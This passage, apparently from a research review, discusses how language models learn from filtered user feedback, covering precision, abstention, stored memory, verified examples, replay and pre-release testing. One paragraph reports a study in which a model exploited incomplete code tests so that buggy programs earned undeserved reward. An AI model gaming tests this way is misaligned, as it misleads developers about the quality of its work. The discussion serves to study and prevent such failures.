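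Results from the shop may also overstate the effect of a few training examples. Before training, the model completed a purchase in only 19% of test tasks, usually running out of steps first. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it completed a purchase in 99%, but the average score of a completed purchase fell slightly, from 67 to 63. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to press "Buy Now". A few examples can teach this habit, and one example of giving up can undo it. A subtler skill might take many more examples to learn or unlearn.

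Zhou and colleagues controlled precision directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems and varied how many of them passed all the tests. Before this training, the model solved about 20% of new problems on its first try.

| Share of training solutions that were correct | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
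| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to precision, the share of solutions that were correct, which is good evidence that precision matters. But the model still improved when three quarters of the solutions were wrong. The wrong solutions did harm mostly by taking the place of correct ones. In a related experiment, training only on solutions that failed at least one test left first-try success unchanged, although it lowered the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries by 3.2 points.

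Several differences could explain why a few failures did so much more damage in the shop. The shop runs had a handful of lessons instead of 1,300, and their failures all reinforced the same bad habit. Each night's training also started from the previous night's adapter, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained a new adapter from the original model every time and kept a set of verified examples in the data.

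### Accepting more or abstaining more

A stricter filter usually misses more successes. In another test, Zhou and colleagues found that including 25% wrong solutions lowered the score by 1.6 points, while discarding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem made no measurable difference. But they kept the total number of training examples the same and still had correct solutions to every problem. A filter based on user reactions, by contrast, may miss every success on tasks where people rarely say anything clear.

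The harm from abstaining therefore depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time, and its developer replaces a filter that accepts 60% of successes and 10% of failures with one that accepts 15% and 0.5%. Precision rises from 60% to 88%. A personal assistant with 30 tasks a day would get about one lesson a day instead of six, and might show the same fading as Kongsilp's runs. A product with a million tasks a day would still get 34,000 lessons, so its developer can abstain much more often.

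Letting a filter abstain also stops helping once its precision is high. In the shape-selection game studied by Chen and colleagues, a filter that could label reactions neutral produced slightly cleaner data than one that had to choose between positive and negative, but the model learned better from the second filter's larger, noisier set. Both filters were already accurate, so there was little to gain from being stricter.

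Strict filters can take time to show their advantage. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested agents that store past attempts and imitate them later. A driving agent with a strict filter did worse at first than a version with error-free records, but did better after about 2,000 runs. With a loose filter, the gap with the error-free version kept growing. A short trial could lead a developer to choose the wrong filter.

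### Larger models and stored feedback

A system can store feedback as text instead of using it to change a model's weights. In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user comment on answers to tasks from 11 datasets covering general, legal and academic subjects. Most of the systems they tested saved these conversations and looked up relevant ones when answering new questions.

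Specialised memory systems didn't consistently beat a plain search of the old conversations. Performance went up and down as the researchers added batches of 100 conversations, especially on the legal and academic tasks. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on answers the simulated user liked produced small gains, from 71.5 to 71.9 on academic tasks and from 46.4 to 48.3 on legal ones.

Ai and colleagues then varied how readily the simulated user gave likes. Two simple search systems improved when likes went almost only to the best answers. One memory system, A-Mem, did best at a middle setting, and its performance dropped sharply at the strictest, perhaps because it needed a wider range of examples.

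Their results are weak evidence that larger models use feedback better. With the same stored conversations and one of the plain search methods, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores changed by −0.2, −0.4 and +1.4 points in the three subjects. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.7, 0.9 and 2.4 points. But the simulated user could consult the reference answers or grading criteria, so its comments were probably more accurate than those of real people.

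Li and colleagues tested two rounds of weight updates on MemoryBench with an 8-billion-parameter model, and every method improved in both. Two rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, since Kongsilp's self-judging runs also improved for several days before declining. Zhou and colleagues' game-writing model improved for three rounds, and the share of its games that started cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2%, but its filter was a program that launched each game, not users' reactions. Chen and colleagues' model learned from real people for six rounds, but only in a narrow game. Meta trained 15 versions of its chat characters with a larger model, but relied mainly on annotators. None of these studies shows whether a large model that learns mainly from its users' reactions would keep improving for months.

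### Verified outcomes

Adding verified examples is a simple way to raise precision, but reaching high precision can take many of them. If a filter provides six lessons a day and 60% are correct, adding six verified lessons a day raises the correct share to 80%. Reaching 95% would take 42 verified lessons a day, so the model would be learning mainly from those.

Requiring two kinds of evidence can be more efficient. Suppose an automatic check accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, so its approval multiplies the odds of success by 4.5. If the user's approval multiplies them by 6 and the two make unrelated mistakes, approval from both multiplies them by 27. For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, precision (the share of accepted attempts that are successes) rises from 60% with the user's approval alone to 87% with both. The improvement is smaller if both accept the same failures, as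 when neither the user nor the automatic tests catch a defect in code.

Verified examples can also help keep training stable over repeated updates. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that, in its statistical model, repeated training on purely synthetic data can't improve on the first model. A filter can add outside information, but mistaken reactions make that information unreliable. In each round, Zhou and colleagues mixed the accepted games with 111 verified ones. Chen and colleagues kept data from 25 games between people and retrained most versions from scratch on everything collected so far. The versions that continued from the previous round's weights did worst, and one began producing invalid moves such as "Deselect select". Those versions also used a different training method, KTO, so the continued training may not be the cause.

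### Balanced replay

Replay can reduce forgetting, but replaying the most recent successes preserves any imbalance between skills. Kongsilp proposes replaying equal numbers of lessons from each skill instead, but hasn't tested this. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, it would have raised retail's share of the training from about a quarter to half. But the few retail lessons would have appeared more often, with the same risk of harmful repetition. Balanced replay also wouldn't have protected telecom, which had no lessons to replay.

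Penalising unnecessary changes can help protect skills that recent feedback doesn't cover. Li and colleagues do this by keeping the predictions of their adapter for general fixes close to the original model's. After training on real feedback, its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning changed by only 0.1 points.

Training data also needs a balance of answers that should be changed and answers that should be left alone. When Li and colleagues trained their adapter for optional refinements only on answers that needed refining, the system's score on following exact instructions fell to 57.6%, about 8 points below the original model's. It scored 69.7% when the training data also included answers that needed no change. A filter that collects only complaints could similarly teach a model to change answers that were already good.

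### Checks before release

A developer can test each update on verified tasks and keep the old version if the new one is worse. The test has to be large enough to detect the damage it is meant to catch. Kongsilp's version 3 runs lost a little under one point a night between days 14 and 60. On 50 pass-or-fail tasks with a success rate near 50%, chance gives each score a standard error of about 7 points, so comparing each model with the previous night's would almost never reveal the decline.

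Comparing each update with the best earlier version is better. If the model lost 0.9 points a night, the total loss would exceed twice the standard error of the difference after about 22 nights with 50 tasks, or 8 nights with 400.

The test also has to cover skills that the model hasn't practised recently, and the developer should check the score for each skill separately. In customer service, a developer who tested only airline tasks would have approved the larger model trained on true outcomes, even though its telecom score fell by 22 points. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar problem with incomplete tests of code. The model's tendency to exploit these tests didn't grow during training, and its average results looked acceptable. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that the researchers could have identified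 in advance.

When an update fails the test, the developer has to restore the old weights and remove the lessons added since the last good version. Otherwise, the next night's training may cause the same collapse. The run that collapsed under version 3 of the reader stayed at 0 for all 60 days because it kept replaying its bad lessons.
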